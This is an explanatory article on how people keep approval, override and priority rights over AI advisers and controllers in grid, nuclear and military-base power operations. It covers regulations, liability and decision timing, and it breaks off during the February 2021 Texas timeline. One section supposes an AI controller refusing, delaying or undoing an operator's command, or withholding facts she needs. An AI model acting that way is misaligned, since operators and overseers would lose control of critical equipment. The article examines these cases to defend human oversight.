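# Human authority over AI in critical energy operations: approval, override and priority

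## What does it mean for a person to have the last word over an automated energy decision?

An electric power system has to match supply to demand at every moment. In a grid control room, a power plant or the utility office of a military base, an operator watches measurements on a screen and sends commands to generators, batteries and switches. Software has helped with this for decades. It collects the measurements, works out the state of the network, calculates the cheapest way to run the generators and in some cases sends them instructions. Older programs follow rules that an engineer wrote, but some newer software learns its behaviour from data or builds on a language model. Utilities and armed forces therefore have to work out how such systems can take part in critical decisions while a person keeps the final say.

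The question is older than AI. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. The definition doesn't mention learning, so it covers a thermostat as well as a relay that cuts off a faulty power line. The relay has far more authority to act than most of the AI now in use.

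A hypothetical military base draws 12 megawatts (MW): 3 MW for a command centre, 2 MW for a hospital, 2 MW for housing and 5 MW for a leased data centre. If the main grid fails, the base can run by itself as a microgrid, a local network of generators and users, but its own generators supply only 7 MW. A person or an automated system then has to decide which users lose power.

### From the sensor to the breaker

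Suppose the main grid has just failed. Within a fraction of a second, protection (relays and similar devices that guard equipment against damage) opens the breaker, a heavy-current switch that connects the base to the grid. An automatic scheme then disconnects the data centre, because its 12 MW demand would overload generators that can supply only 7 MW. No person is involved in either step. An hour later, the command centre, hospital and housing are using all 7 MW, with nothing in reserve, and a bearing in one of the generators begins to run hot. This problem develops slowly enough for a person to decide what to do.

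The decision starts with a temperature sensor on the bearing. A small computer beside the generator turns the sensor's signal into a number and sends it over the base's network to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. The software compares the number with a limit and displays an alarm on the operator's screen. The operator checks the other readings and decides to take 2 MW off the generator. If she did only that, output would fall below demand and the frequency of the whole microgrid would drop. So she first opens the breaker that feeds the housing, which removes 2 MW of demand, and then lowers the generator's setpoint, the target output that its controller maintains. The controller cuts the fuel until the output matches the setpoint. New readings on the screen show her whether both commands worked.

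An AI adviser sits beside this chain, between the control software and the screen. It reads the same measurements, displays a warning that the bearing is probably failing, and recommends disconnecting the housing and reducing the generator by 2 MW. If the operator ignores it, the equipment stays as it is. An AI controller is part of the chain. It sends the setpoint and the breaker command itself, and the screen shows what it did. The adviser and the controller could run the same model on the same data; the difference is whether the model's output can reach the equipment without going through a person.

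(An adviser can still steer the result, since people sometimes follow automated advice against other evidence in front of them, a tendency called automation bias.)

### Approval, override and priority

"The last word" can mean at least three different rights, and a person can hold one without the others. Reliability rules, licences and the military chain of command determine who holds each.

An approval right means an action does not happen until a named person agrees to it. At the base, the AI adviser recommends disconnecting the housing, and the breaker stays closed until the operator accepts.

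An override right is the right to stop, reverse or replace an automated action. For example, if an AI controller disconnects housing without asking the operator, to protect an overheating generator, she can close the breaker to restore power and deal with the generator another way.

A priority right means that a person's command, or a person's ranking of loads, prevails when it conflicts with the software's choice. At the base, the command centre, hospital and housing together need exactly 7 MW, as do the data centre and hospital, or the data centre and housing. Software designed only to serve as many megawatts as possible would rank these combinations equally. If an engineer also programmed it to count the income from the lease, it would keep the data centre on and leave the command centre without power. A commander with a priority right can put the command centre and hospital first, and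 the software must then work within that ranking.

A person may be able to approve the automated start-up of an offshore oil and gas platform but not override it once it is under way. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, describes in POWER Magazine the Yggdrasil project off Norway, where the operator Aker BP eventually aims to have a "one-button start-up". Pumps, compressors and subsurface drives have to come online in a precise, interdependent order, and Koch says a single misstep can lose as much as a week of production. The person who presses the button approves the whole sequence, but can halt it partway through, with half of the pumps running, only if an engineer has designed safe stopping points into it.

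Automatic load shedding deliberately disconnects some users to keep the rest supplied. It happens without anyone's approval, but an operator can usually reconnect the users later, so she has a right to override but not to approve. The commander may have neither right, because he ranks the loads, perhaps months earlier and from another building, without access to the controls. The operator may be able to approve and reverse every action but have no right to change his ranking.

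Approval also lets a person block what the software proposes but not order something else, so it is useless if the software proposes nothing. Refusing a proposal can also cause harm. If the operator declines to disconnect the housing and does nothing else, the bearing keeps heating until protection trips the generator, and then more of the base than the housing loses power. When events move too fast for a considered decision, the person can approve a class of actions in advance, within stated limits. This is called preauthorisation. The automatic disconnection of the data centre is an example, provided that somebody with the authority agreed to the scheme beforehand.

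### Approving, vetoing and letting it run

Human factors researchers have a standard vocabulary for how much a machine does by itself. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can use this framework to decide which stages to automate, and how far. The base, for instance, could fully automate temperature readings and leave the choice of action entirely to the operator.

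For choosing and carrying out an action, they used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank. Here is the scale applied to the hot generator.

| Level | What the software does | At the base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator works out a response alone |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | The screen suggests disconnecting the housing |
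| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The operator clicks "accept" and the breaker opens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The breaker opens in 60 seconds unless she clicks "stop" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The breaker opens and a message appears |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | She may find out from a phone call |
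| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | She has no part in it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for authority because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If she is on the telephone or her screen has frozen, the system does nothing at level 5 but opens the breaker at level 6. A manufacturer could describe both designs as keeping a human in the loop, but only level 5 requires her approval. Level 6 gives her a veto, which is useful only if the countdown is longer than the time she needs to notice the message, understand it and decide.

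From level 7 upwards the software acts first, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ mainly in what the operator learns afterwards. The scale doesn't specify whether she can reverse the action, so one level 7 system could have a working manual switch and another could have none. It also doesn't cover whose ranking of loads prevails. The scale therefore describes approval well, override only in part and priority hardly at all, and a specification that calls only for "level 6" leaves the rights of override and priority open.

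Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human operators in process control, replied to Kaber's critique of such scales and agreed with much of it. They accept that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they find the discrepancy between the models' predictions and real-life observations frustrating. The levels are still useful for stating what a design permits, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well an operator will do at level 5 compared with level 6.

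### What AI does in energy control today

Most AI in the energy sector works at the first two stages, gathering and analysing information. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, listed its AI tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). In August 2025 it was using two machine-learning forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large users that can vary their consumption. Both update every hour and forecast from two hours to a week ahead. A tool to detect faulty market prices was still in development. ERCOT listed advising operators during an emergency, such as on when to shed load, only as a potential use of language models, and cautioned that the models' probabilistic nature restricts their reliability in critical applications.

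Other, more limited evidence supports the same conclusion. POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid* cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives in which 96% called AI a strategic focus and 42% put their companies at an exploratory or early stage. The survey mixed utilities with oil, gas and renewables companies, and it polled executives rather than control room staff. But the trials the article lists are cameras that spot cracked utility poles, checks on manually entered data, and chatbots for customers during outages, none of which involves operating a breaker. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade news, reports that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on AI forecasting.

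Military installations seem to be at a similar point. *Leaning Into AI for Energy Systems Control* (Yousef, spring 2026) describes a pilot at an unnamed base with ageing equipment. The AI raised alerts about anomalies in the electrical network and recommended specific cable segments or components to inspect, each with an explanation and a confidence score. For 90 days, the base's energy and maintenance teams reviewed every alert and logged the correct diagnoses. Yousef, the energy manager of Camp Lemonnier in Djibouti, advises other bases to begin with passive monitoring and add autonomy only after extensive testing. The article does not report how many alerts were wrong, which would be the most useful figure for deciding whether to add autonomy.

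Some AI already acts without human approval, mostly where a mistake would do little harm. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and other software that shifts consumption to cheaper hours. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, the heating and cooling software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. RAND also reports that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, which is much closer to operating the grid's breakers. It names no operator and does not say whether a person confirms each switching action.

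The same researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that its overall performance began to decline as more of its operators acquired AI. Operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves by those who had it. This complicates the question of authority, because an operator can have full authority over her own software and still spend her shift reacting to a neighbour's.

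Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Koch, whose company sells control systems, calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision.

### What "cannot be subordinated to software" requires

Koch also lists "human operators retain final authority" among the requirements for industrial AI. Taken alone, the phrase would fit almost any machine with an off switch. A stricter requirement is that software cannot take priority over the human command. This requirement breaks down into four conditions that an engineer can check against real equipment.

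Having the last word means that the software cannot refuse the person's command. Suppose the operator orders the housing reconnected, and an AI controller has calculated that this would leave too little reserve. The controller may warn her, but if the breaker closes only once the controller's calculation permits it, the controller has the last word.

For an operator to have the last word, the software also cannot delay her command. Much control software recalculates its plan in cycles. If a design holds her order until the next cycle, say five minutes later, she doesn't have the last word during those five minutes. A confirmation prompt also delays the command, but she decides when that delay ends.

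The third condition, that the software cannot undo the command afterwards, is the easiest to overlook. If the operator disconnects the data centre by hand but the controller keeps its old objective, it will register 5 MW of unserved demand and reconnect the data centre on its next cycle. Her order will have lasted five minutes, even though nothing has malfunctioned. A manual command therefore has to stay in force until a person releases it.

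Finally, the software cannot withhold, even by accident, the facts she needs to give the command. If a screen shows a recommended plan but not that the bearing temperature is forty minutes old, she keeps all her formal rights but sees no reason to use them. Bad data can remain in such systems for a long time. ERCOT traced most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous inputs to its dispatch software, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months.

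Protective equipment can still override the operator. If she closes a breaker onto a damaged cable, a relay opens it again almost at once, as it should. Modern relays are small computers, so software has overridden her command. This is acceptable because engineers fixed the relay's limits in advance, anyone can inspect them, and its job is to protect equipment, not to allocate power between, say, a hospital and a data centre. An AI controller that blocks a command because it predicts damage is a harder case. Its prediction may well be right, but it may also be wrong in a way that no engineer wrote down or could have checked. The four conditions therefore apply to the controller in full, while separate protection blocks the commands that would actually wreck the generator.

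## Who holds this authority by law, and who answers for its use?

In the United States, most binding rules on who controls the power system predate modern AI and don't mention it. They place duties on companies, and some require them to use certified or licensed people. American agencies have written about AI in energy control, but mostly as advice that utilities can legally ignore. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the part that matters for electricity doesn't apply until December 2027.

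If an operator refuses an AI adviser's recommendation and her employer objects, she can cite a guidance document to argue her case, but a binding rule may give her a legal defence.

### The grid: a duty on the company, a certificate for the person

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States, where they have been mandatory since 2007. The central duty is in NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6), which requires that each transmission operator "shall act to maintain the reliability of its Transmission Operator Area", through its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions. Balancing authorities, which match supply and demand across a region, have the same duty.

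In these standards, a "Transmission Operator" is a company, and the person on shift is a "System Operator". The duty to act therefore falls on the company, and the sentence that imposes it doesn't require a human to perform the action. A company could in principle meet that duty with software that switches a line by itself.

A message that an AI system composes and sends to another company on its own doesn't seem to qualify as an Operating Instruction, which NERC's glossary defines as a command by "operating personnel". If a system operator gives the instruction, power plants and distribution companies must comply unless it "cannot be physically implemented or it would violate safety, equipment, regulatory, or statutory requirements". A company that can't comply must inform the sender.

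These exceptions help with the hard case of an AI controller that blocks a command because it predicts damage. Suppose a system operator orders a power plant to raise its output, and the plant's software predicts that a bearing will fail. The plant might call this an equipment requirement, but under TOP-001-6 a company that refuses an order has to produce a copy of the requirement as evidence. A manufacturer's temperature limit would qualify, though a forecast not tied to a written limit probably wouldn't. A plant that wants its software's predictions to count should therefore turn them into documented limits beforehand.

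Reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wide area, rank above both kinds of company. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017), the version of standard IRO-001-4 that Québec's energy regulator adopted, states in nearly the same words that each coordinator "shall act to address the reliability of its Reliability Coordinator Area" and that the companies below it must follow its instructions, with the same exceptions. NERC chose the broad term "Operating Instruction" after FERC argued that directives "should be mandatory at all times, and not just during emergencies". This gives one control room a right of priority over another, but it doesn't settle whether a person prevails over the software in her own control room.

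TOP-001-6 gives system operators on shift one approval right. Transmission companies and balancing authorities must give them "the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance" of control equipment and of "monitoring and assessment capabilities". An AI adviser could reasonably count as one of those capabilities. If it does, engineers can't take it offline for a planned update without a system operator's agreement. The operator gains no new power over what the adviser recommends.

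NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) is the standard that comes closest to requiring a human. Companies must staff the real-time positions that perform reliability tasks with system operators who hold a NERC certificate. Uncertified "personnel" may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who "has ultimate responsibility for the performance of the reliability-related tasks". It's unclear whether "personnel" could include an AI system. That reading would treat the software like a trainee and make the operator answer for its work without giving her any new means to stop it. The required areas of competence include emergency operations and protection, but not the assessment of automated advice.

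Operators can also leave their formal authority unused. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The US–Canada task force that investigated it reported in 2004 that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand (load shedding) around Cleveland and Akron before a critical line failed could have averted the wider collapse. It recommended action to "shield operators who initiate load shedding pursuant to approved guidelines from liability or retaliation". It also wanted regulators to affirm publicly that shedding load under such guidelines is not a sign of operator failure.

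An alarm system at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility, had failed that afternoon, and for more than an hour its operators didn't realise how weak their grid had become. That was a bigger problem than fear of blame, which the recommendation addressed. An operator is unlikely to black out a city, even when it's the right decision, if she expects to lose her job or be sued for it.

The hypothetical base probably falls outside all these standards. They cover the "Bulk Electric System", which broadly means lines of 100 kilovolts or more and larger generators. A 12 MW base is well below that scale, so its operator is unlikely to need a NERC certificate. Her authority comes from her employer and the military.

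### Nuclear plants: only licensed people may move the controls

Nuclear rules tie authority much more closely to individual people. Section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, published in eCFR (the government's continuously updated online code), sets conditions for reactor licences. Paragraph (i) bars a plant's owner from permitting manipulation of the controls "by anyone who is not a licensed operator or senior operator". The accompanying definitions in eCFR limit "controls" to mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which governs whether the nuclear reaction speeds up or slows down. They also define an operator as an "individual" licensed to manipulate a control, so an AI system can't hold that licence.

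Paragraph (j) covers other equipment that may affect the reactor's power, such as a valve elsewhere in the plant that changes the temperature of the water returning to the core. Staff may operate it "only with the knowledge and consent of an operator or senior operator" who is present at the controls. This right of approval requires more than the click at level 5 of the automation scale, because the operator has to know about the action as well as agree to it. The rules also require a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the plant is running, so that someone is there to ask. A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift.

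An AI adviser is compatible with these paragraphs as long as licensed people decide what to do with its recommendations, but an AI controller that changes reactor power on its own is very hard to reconcile with them.

Licensed staff also have a limited power to break the plant's own rules. Paragraph (x) permits "reasonable action that departs from a license condition" or a technical specification in an emergency. The action must be immediately necessary to protect the public, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would protect them equally well. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paper *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the lowest-ranking person who may approve. An adviser could recommend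 a departure that no procedure contains, but a person of at least that rank would have to approve it before anyone acted on it.

Paragraph (dd) lets a plant depart from its licence in a national security emergency, which only Congress or the President can establish. The departure must be immediately necessary for objectives that the national command authority designates through the NRC. The requirement for a senior operator's approval applies only to departures under paragraph (x), and paragraph (dd) has no equivalent. Military priorities can therefore affect decisions in a civilian control room, but they must come through the NRC rather than from a local commander.

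The NRC has since loosened the consent requirement in one part of its rules. Part 53, an optional licensing route for new commercial reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, 2026). It permits load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside instructions or signals. Section 50.54 doesn't currently allow this, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm alert.

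eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows load following if at least one safeguard is "immediately capable of refusing demands" that could threaten safe operation. The safeguard can be a licensed person, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system set to act earlier than the reactor's ordinary protection. A plant may therefore leave the decision to refuse entirely to software.

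Part 53 also replaces the operator's consent with monitoring for some actions. Under section 50.54(j), staff need an operator's knowledge and consent to use equipment other than the controls that affects reactor power. Under Part 53, they may use it "only while plant conditions are being monitored" by a licensed person, and even this condition does not apply during load following. The ban on unlicensed people manipulating the controls remains. There's a reasonable engineering case for the change, since a reactor that safely follows demand can support a grid with a lot of wind and solar power. But it shows that regulators will give up prior approval for routine actions if they trust the limits on those actions.

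If a human system operator in a distant grid control room asks the plant for more power, Part 53 allows the plant's software to reject the request, and NERC's safety exception would usually allow this too. A rule that "software cannot refuse the person's command" therefore needs to specify which person. Software that rejects an outside request to protect the reactor may be working as intended, but if it blocks the plant's own licensed operator, it takes away her authority.

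### The European Union: a right to disregard and stop

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems directly. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including AI intended as a safety component "in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

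Article 14 requires a high-risk system's provider, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also have a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state.

This is an override right, stated unusually directly. It isn't a general approval right, since an AI controller may act first if a person can then reverse or stop it. It also doesn't give anyone's ranking of loads priority over another's. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a requirement that NERC's certification standard lacks.

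It is uncertain how many energy systems this will cover. The preamble to the 2024 text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A system that warns of an overheating generator might well qualify, but a program that schedules generators at the lowest cost might not, even though its mistakes could leave an operator with too little reserve. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so a European military base's own microgrid controller could fall outside it.

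### Military bases: command authority and utility contracts

An installation commander's authority over the base's electricity comes mainly from command, which the armed forces assign through rank and appointment. Federal law (50 U.S.C. 797) also lets military commanders issue orders to protect the property under their command, but no single American law gives an installation commander final authority over the base's electricity. If the base's own staff run its power system, the commander can order them to disconnect the leased data centre and keep the command centre supplied.

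He may have less power if a company owns the wires. Under 10 U.S.C. 2688, the military departments can transfer a base's utility system to a private or municipal utility. The operator may then work for that utility, and the commander's ranking of loads binds her employer only as far as the contract provides. A contracting officer, not the commander, normally has the power to change that contract. The data centre's lease may include promises about electricity as well. Before anyone programs his ranking into a controller, a lawyer should check that he is entitled to impose it. (Separate laws and policies determine which loads come first.)

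Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, often cited as the American rule on human control of military AI, covers autonomous weapon systems. Its 2023 version requires their designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A microgrid controller is not a weapon, even if a missile-warning radar depends on it, and disconnecting a hospital's power is not a use of force in the directive's sense. Applying the directive by analogy wouldn't settle whether a person must approve each action or only be able to stop it, because "appropriate levels" could mean either.

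The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also cover non-combat uses and make personnel responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. They don't specify who may override software that is about to disconnect a building.

### Advice, and regulators still asking questions

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations recommends that the operator have "the final input". This is close to saying that the operator should have the last word, but "input" is an odd choice, because a person can provide the final input to a calculation and still have no power to reject its result. A white paper is also not a standard, so nobody can penalise a utility for ignoring it.

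The most detailed advice comes from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, which published guidance in December 2025 with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies tell infrastructure companies to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop" and say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. If a system only makes recommendations, they suggest reviewing those through the company's existing process for approving changes. They advise more caution where AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before the operator notices.

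The agencies are blunter about responsibility: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." That could mean the control room operator, the manager who bought the software or the engineer who trained the model. Elsewhere, the agencies advise companies to define these roles in advance to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that an AI product can give improper advice, and they want contracts to leave control over disabling AI features with the infrastructure operator.

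State regulators are still finding out what AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered gas, water and electric utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, the review covers how companies use AI and which types they use, and the commission will use the answers to decide what future regulation is necessary. The duty to report is binding, but it doesn't by itself give a control room operator any new right.

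Connecticut's inquiry is more relevant to authority, though it has only been requested so far. In October 2026 the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the Public Utilities Regulatory Authority for a review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that the review would cover each AI system's level of human oversight and the protocols that govern its use. The article partly presents this as a review of the regulator's own AI, but Tong's remarks are about utilities, which he says use AI to an extent the public can't see. A question about the "level of human oversight" could still get a vague answer. A regulator would learn more by asking whether each system can act without approval and whether anyone can reverse what it does.

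### Who takes the blame for approved advice?

After months of being right, the AI adviser at the base could one night recommend disconnecting the hospital's feeder to save a generator. The operator accepts, but the generator was healthy and the alarm came from a faulty sensor. The log records her name, the time and the word "accepted", but probably not who decided that one temperature sensor was enough, or who set the confidence score that made the recommendation look certain.

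The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb moral and legal responsibility, and so protect the technological system. Designers, managers, software and operators share control, but blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure, even if she had little control over it.

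One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light led operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They came to believe the reactor system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. A presidential commission found the operators had acted wrongly, but it also blamed poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room, which the label "operator error" leaves out.

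Case studies like this show that the pattern can occur, but not how often. Public blame is also different from a legal penalty. If legal penalties followed the pattern Elish describes, they would fall mainly on individual operators.

Penalties on the American grid fall mostly on companies. The Federal Power Act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, before adjustment for inflation, against users, owners and operators of the bulk power system. In a February 2008 case that did not involve AI, an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled two levels of protection while investigating a faulty switch, and the resulting disturbance cut off power to nearly a million customers. The company publicly attributed the event to the engineer, who it said had acted without authorisation, but the company itself paid $25 million to settle the regulators' case.

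A fine on the company doesn't fully protect the operator, because her employer can still discipline or dismiss her. That may matter more to her than the regulator's penalty does to the company. If she follows bad advice, she can point out that the approved tool recommended it, but if she rejects good advice, the log records that she was warned and she has nobody to share the blame with. An employer who wants her to use her right to override has to address this imbalance, much as the 2003 task force wanted to protect people who shed load.

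Nuclear operators are more exposed to personal penalties. Under eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, each operator's personal licence requires her to observe "all applicable rules, regulations, and orders of the Commission". In the late 1980s, after operators slept on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the NRC fined the utility $1.25 million and fined individual operators much smaller amounts. The fined operators weren't a moral crumple zone, because staying awake was within their control.

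Approving bad advice is different, because the NRC's enforcement policy has generally reserved action against individuals for people who knew, or should have known, what was required and failed through intent or careless disregard. An operator who checks a plausible recommendation and is misled by it should usually avoid such action, but one who accepts every recommendation without looking might not. The nuclear rules also give licensed operators considerable control in return for their liability. Unlicensed people can't move the controls, and others need an operator's consent to operate equipment that affects the reactor's power. Elish objects to responsibility without control, and here the two are fairly well matched. Part 53 could change that for load following, although it places those duties on the company that holds the plant's licence.

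Army Regulation 600-20 makes a commander responsible for everything his command does or fails to do, including much that he can't personally control. Commanders fit Elish's description best in this respect. They fit it worst in that the Army assigns this responsibility openly and in advance, while Elish is concerned with blame that is wrongly assigned. Criminal punishment is narrower, because dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice requires wilfulness, neglect or culpable inefficiency. An honest mistake after reasonable checks shouldn't be enough. Removal from command requires much less, since a superior can act on a loss of confidence. A commander who ranked loads soundly could lose his post because a contractor's software applied the ranking badly.

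These American arrangements largely leave out the software's supplier. NERC's standards bind the companies that run the grid, and a vendor can try to limit its own liability by contract. Nuclear suppliers of safety-related "basic components" must by law report defects, but an AI adviser that only makes recommendations would probably not count as a basic component. The EU goes further. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, and the Act allows fines on large companies that break these duties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a recommendation screen makes errors almost impossible to notice, the developer may be held responsible along with the operator who accepted the recommendation.

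Investigators need evidence to determine who is responsible for an action. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to record an AI system's inputs and outputs and to log its actions under an identity separate from ordinary machine and user accounts. If the software instead acts through an operator's account, the log may wrongly attribute its actions, such as opening a breaker, to the operator.

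## When is there time for a person to approve?

At the hypothetical base, the generator bearing overheats slowly, so a person would have time to decide whether to approve disconnecting the housing. A right to approve disconnecting the data centre would be useless when the main grid fails, because there would be no time to use it.

A person's approval is meaningful only if they have enough time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Suppose the hot bearing will trip its generator 20 minutes after the temperature passes the alarm limit. The operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 5 to check the other readings, 2 to decide, and 1 to open the breaker and lower the setpoint. This takes 9 minutes in total, so she can accept or refuse an AI adviser's recommendation with 11 minutes to spare. But if the temperature on her screen is 12 minutes old, she will finish a minute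 after the generator trips.

People usually need more time in an emergency. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, report that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. Operators then have several tasks at once, each with its own deadline, and some tasks have to wait for others. Some emergency tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in her career. An adviser that picks out the one alarm that matters could save her several minutes, though she would need some of that time to check whether it picked the right one.

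### How long each kind of decision allows

Large generators spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry into those blackouts, explains how a grid corrects this. Within seconds, devices at the generators raise output without any instruction from a control room. A central program, automatic generation control, then adjusts selected generators. People step in only after that, by starting more generators, calling on customers who have agreed to cut their use or, as a last resort, ordering load shedding.

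| Decision | Time it allows | Can a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Typically about a tenth of a second to clear a fault on a high-voltage line | No |
| Automatic load shedding | From a fraction of a second to several seconds | No. In Texas, relays disconnect the first 5% of load at 59.3 Hz |
| Second-by-second balancing | A new signal every few seconds | No, but she can take a generator off automatic control |
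| Five-minute dispatch | Five minutes for all the setpoints together | Only the plan as a whole, or a few unusual setpoints |
| Manual load shedding | Usually minutes | Yes, if she sees the problem early enough |
| Day-ahead planning | Hours | Yes |

A promise of human approval is most likely to mislead in five-minute dispatch. Five minutes is long enough for a person to consider one setpoint, but a grid with 300 generators would produce 300 of them in that time, or one per second around the clock. Nobody can approve those individually, so if a company claims its operators do, their approval is only a formality.

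Operators also have to make some decisions well before they need the result. In Texas, one group of customers had 30 minutes to cut their electricity use after an instruction, and another had 10. An operator who expects a shortage at 6 p.m. therefore has to instruct the slower group by 5.30.

### How fast frequency falls

When generation is short, the missing power comes out of the energy stored in the spinning generators, and they slow down. This energy depends on the square of their speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of it. That is why there is a 2 in the formula:

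initial frequency decline = power deficit × nominal frequency / (2 × stored rotational energy)

The base's generators can supply 7 MW and have a combined rating of 8 megavolt-amperes (MVA). Suppose they store 2 seconds of rated output, or 16 MW-seconds. When the main grid fails, demand is 12 MW, 5 MW more than the generators can supply. Frequency then falls at 5 × 60 / (2 × 16), or about 9.4 Hz per second, so it drops from 60 to 57 Hz in about 0.32 seconds. If protection shuts the generators down at 57 Hz, the whole base loses power. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light flashes, so the operator couldn't read the words "disconnect data centre?" in time.

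Frequency falls much more slowly on a large grid. With a deficit of 1% and 4 seconds of stored energy, it declines by 0.01 × 60 / (2 × 4), or 0.075 Hz per second. At that rate it reaches 59.3 Hz in about 9 seconds, which is still too little time for a person to make a considered decision to approve.

Both calculations ignore the generators' response. On a large grid this omission matters a lot, because other generators normally raise their output and stop the fall in frequency long before it reaches 59.3 Hz. It matters much less at the base, where the generators have only 7 MW available and the deficit remains even at full output.

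A battery could give the base's operator more time. A 5 MW battery that responds within a tenth of a second could cover the whole deficit for ten minutes with only about 0.8 megawatt-hours of charge. It would respond before anyone could approve it, but the operator would then have ten minutes to decide which users to disconnect. Heavier generators are a poor substitute, because the base would need 3,000 MW-seconds of stored energy, nearly 190 times what it has, to stretch the fall to 57 Hz over even one minute. The time available for approval therefore depends partly on the system's design, and an engineer can estimate the cost of adding more.

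### Texas, February 2021: minutes to decide

Extreme cold hit Texas in February 2021, and power plants began to fail faster than the grid operator, ERCOT, could replace their output. The worst period was the early hours of 15 February. FERC and NERC reconstructed the events almost minute by minute.

At 12.15 a.m. ERCOT declared an emergency and called on about 850 MW of customers with the 30-minute deadline. At 1.07 it called on those with the 10-minute deadline, and at 1.11 on another group of large users. At 1.20 it ordered transmission companies to shed 1,000 MW. (Another passage of the inquiry's report gives the time as 1.15.) By 1.26 frequency was back at 60 Hz, and an operator could reasonably have thought the order had worked.

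More plants then failed, and Texas lost over 3,000 MW of generation between 1.35 and 1.49. ERCOT ordered another 1,000 MW of load shedding at 1.45 and 3,000 MW at 1.50. At 1.51 frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on protective relays at many generators. If frequency had stayed below that level for all nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, potentially blacking out the whole ERCOT grid. Frequency reached its low of 59.304 Hz at 1.54 and rose back above 59.4 Hz at 1.55, after 4 minutes and 23 seconds below that level. ERCOT ordered 3,500 MW more at 1.55 and 2,000 MW at 2.00, bringing the total to 10,500 MW.

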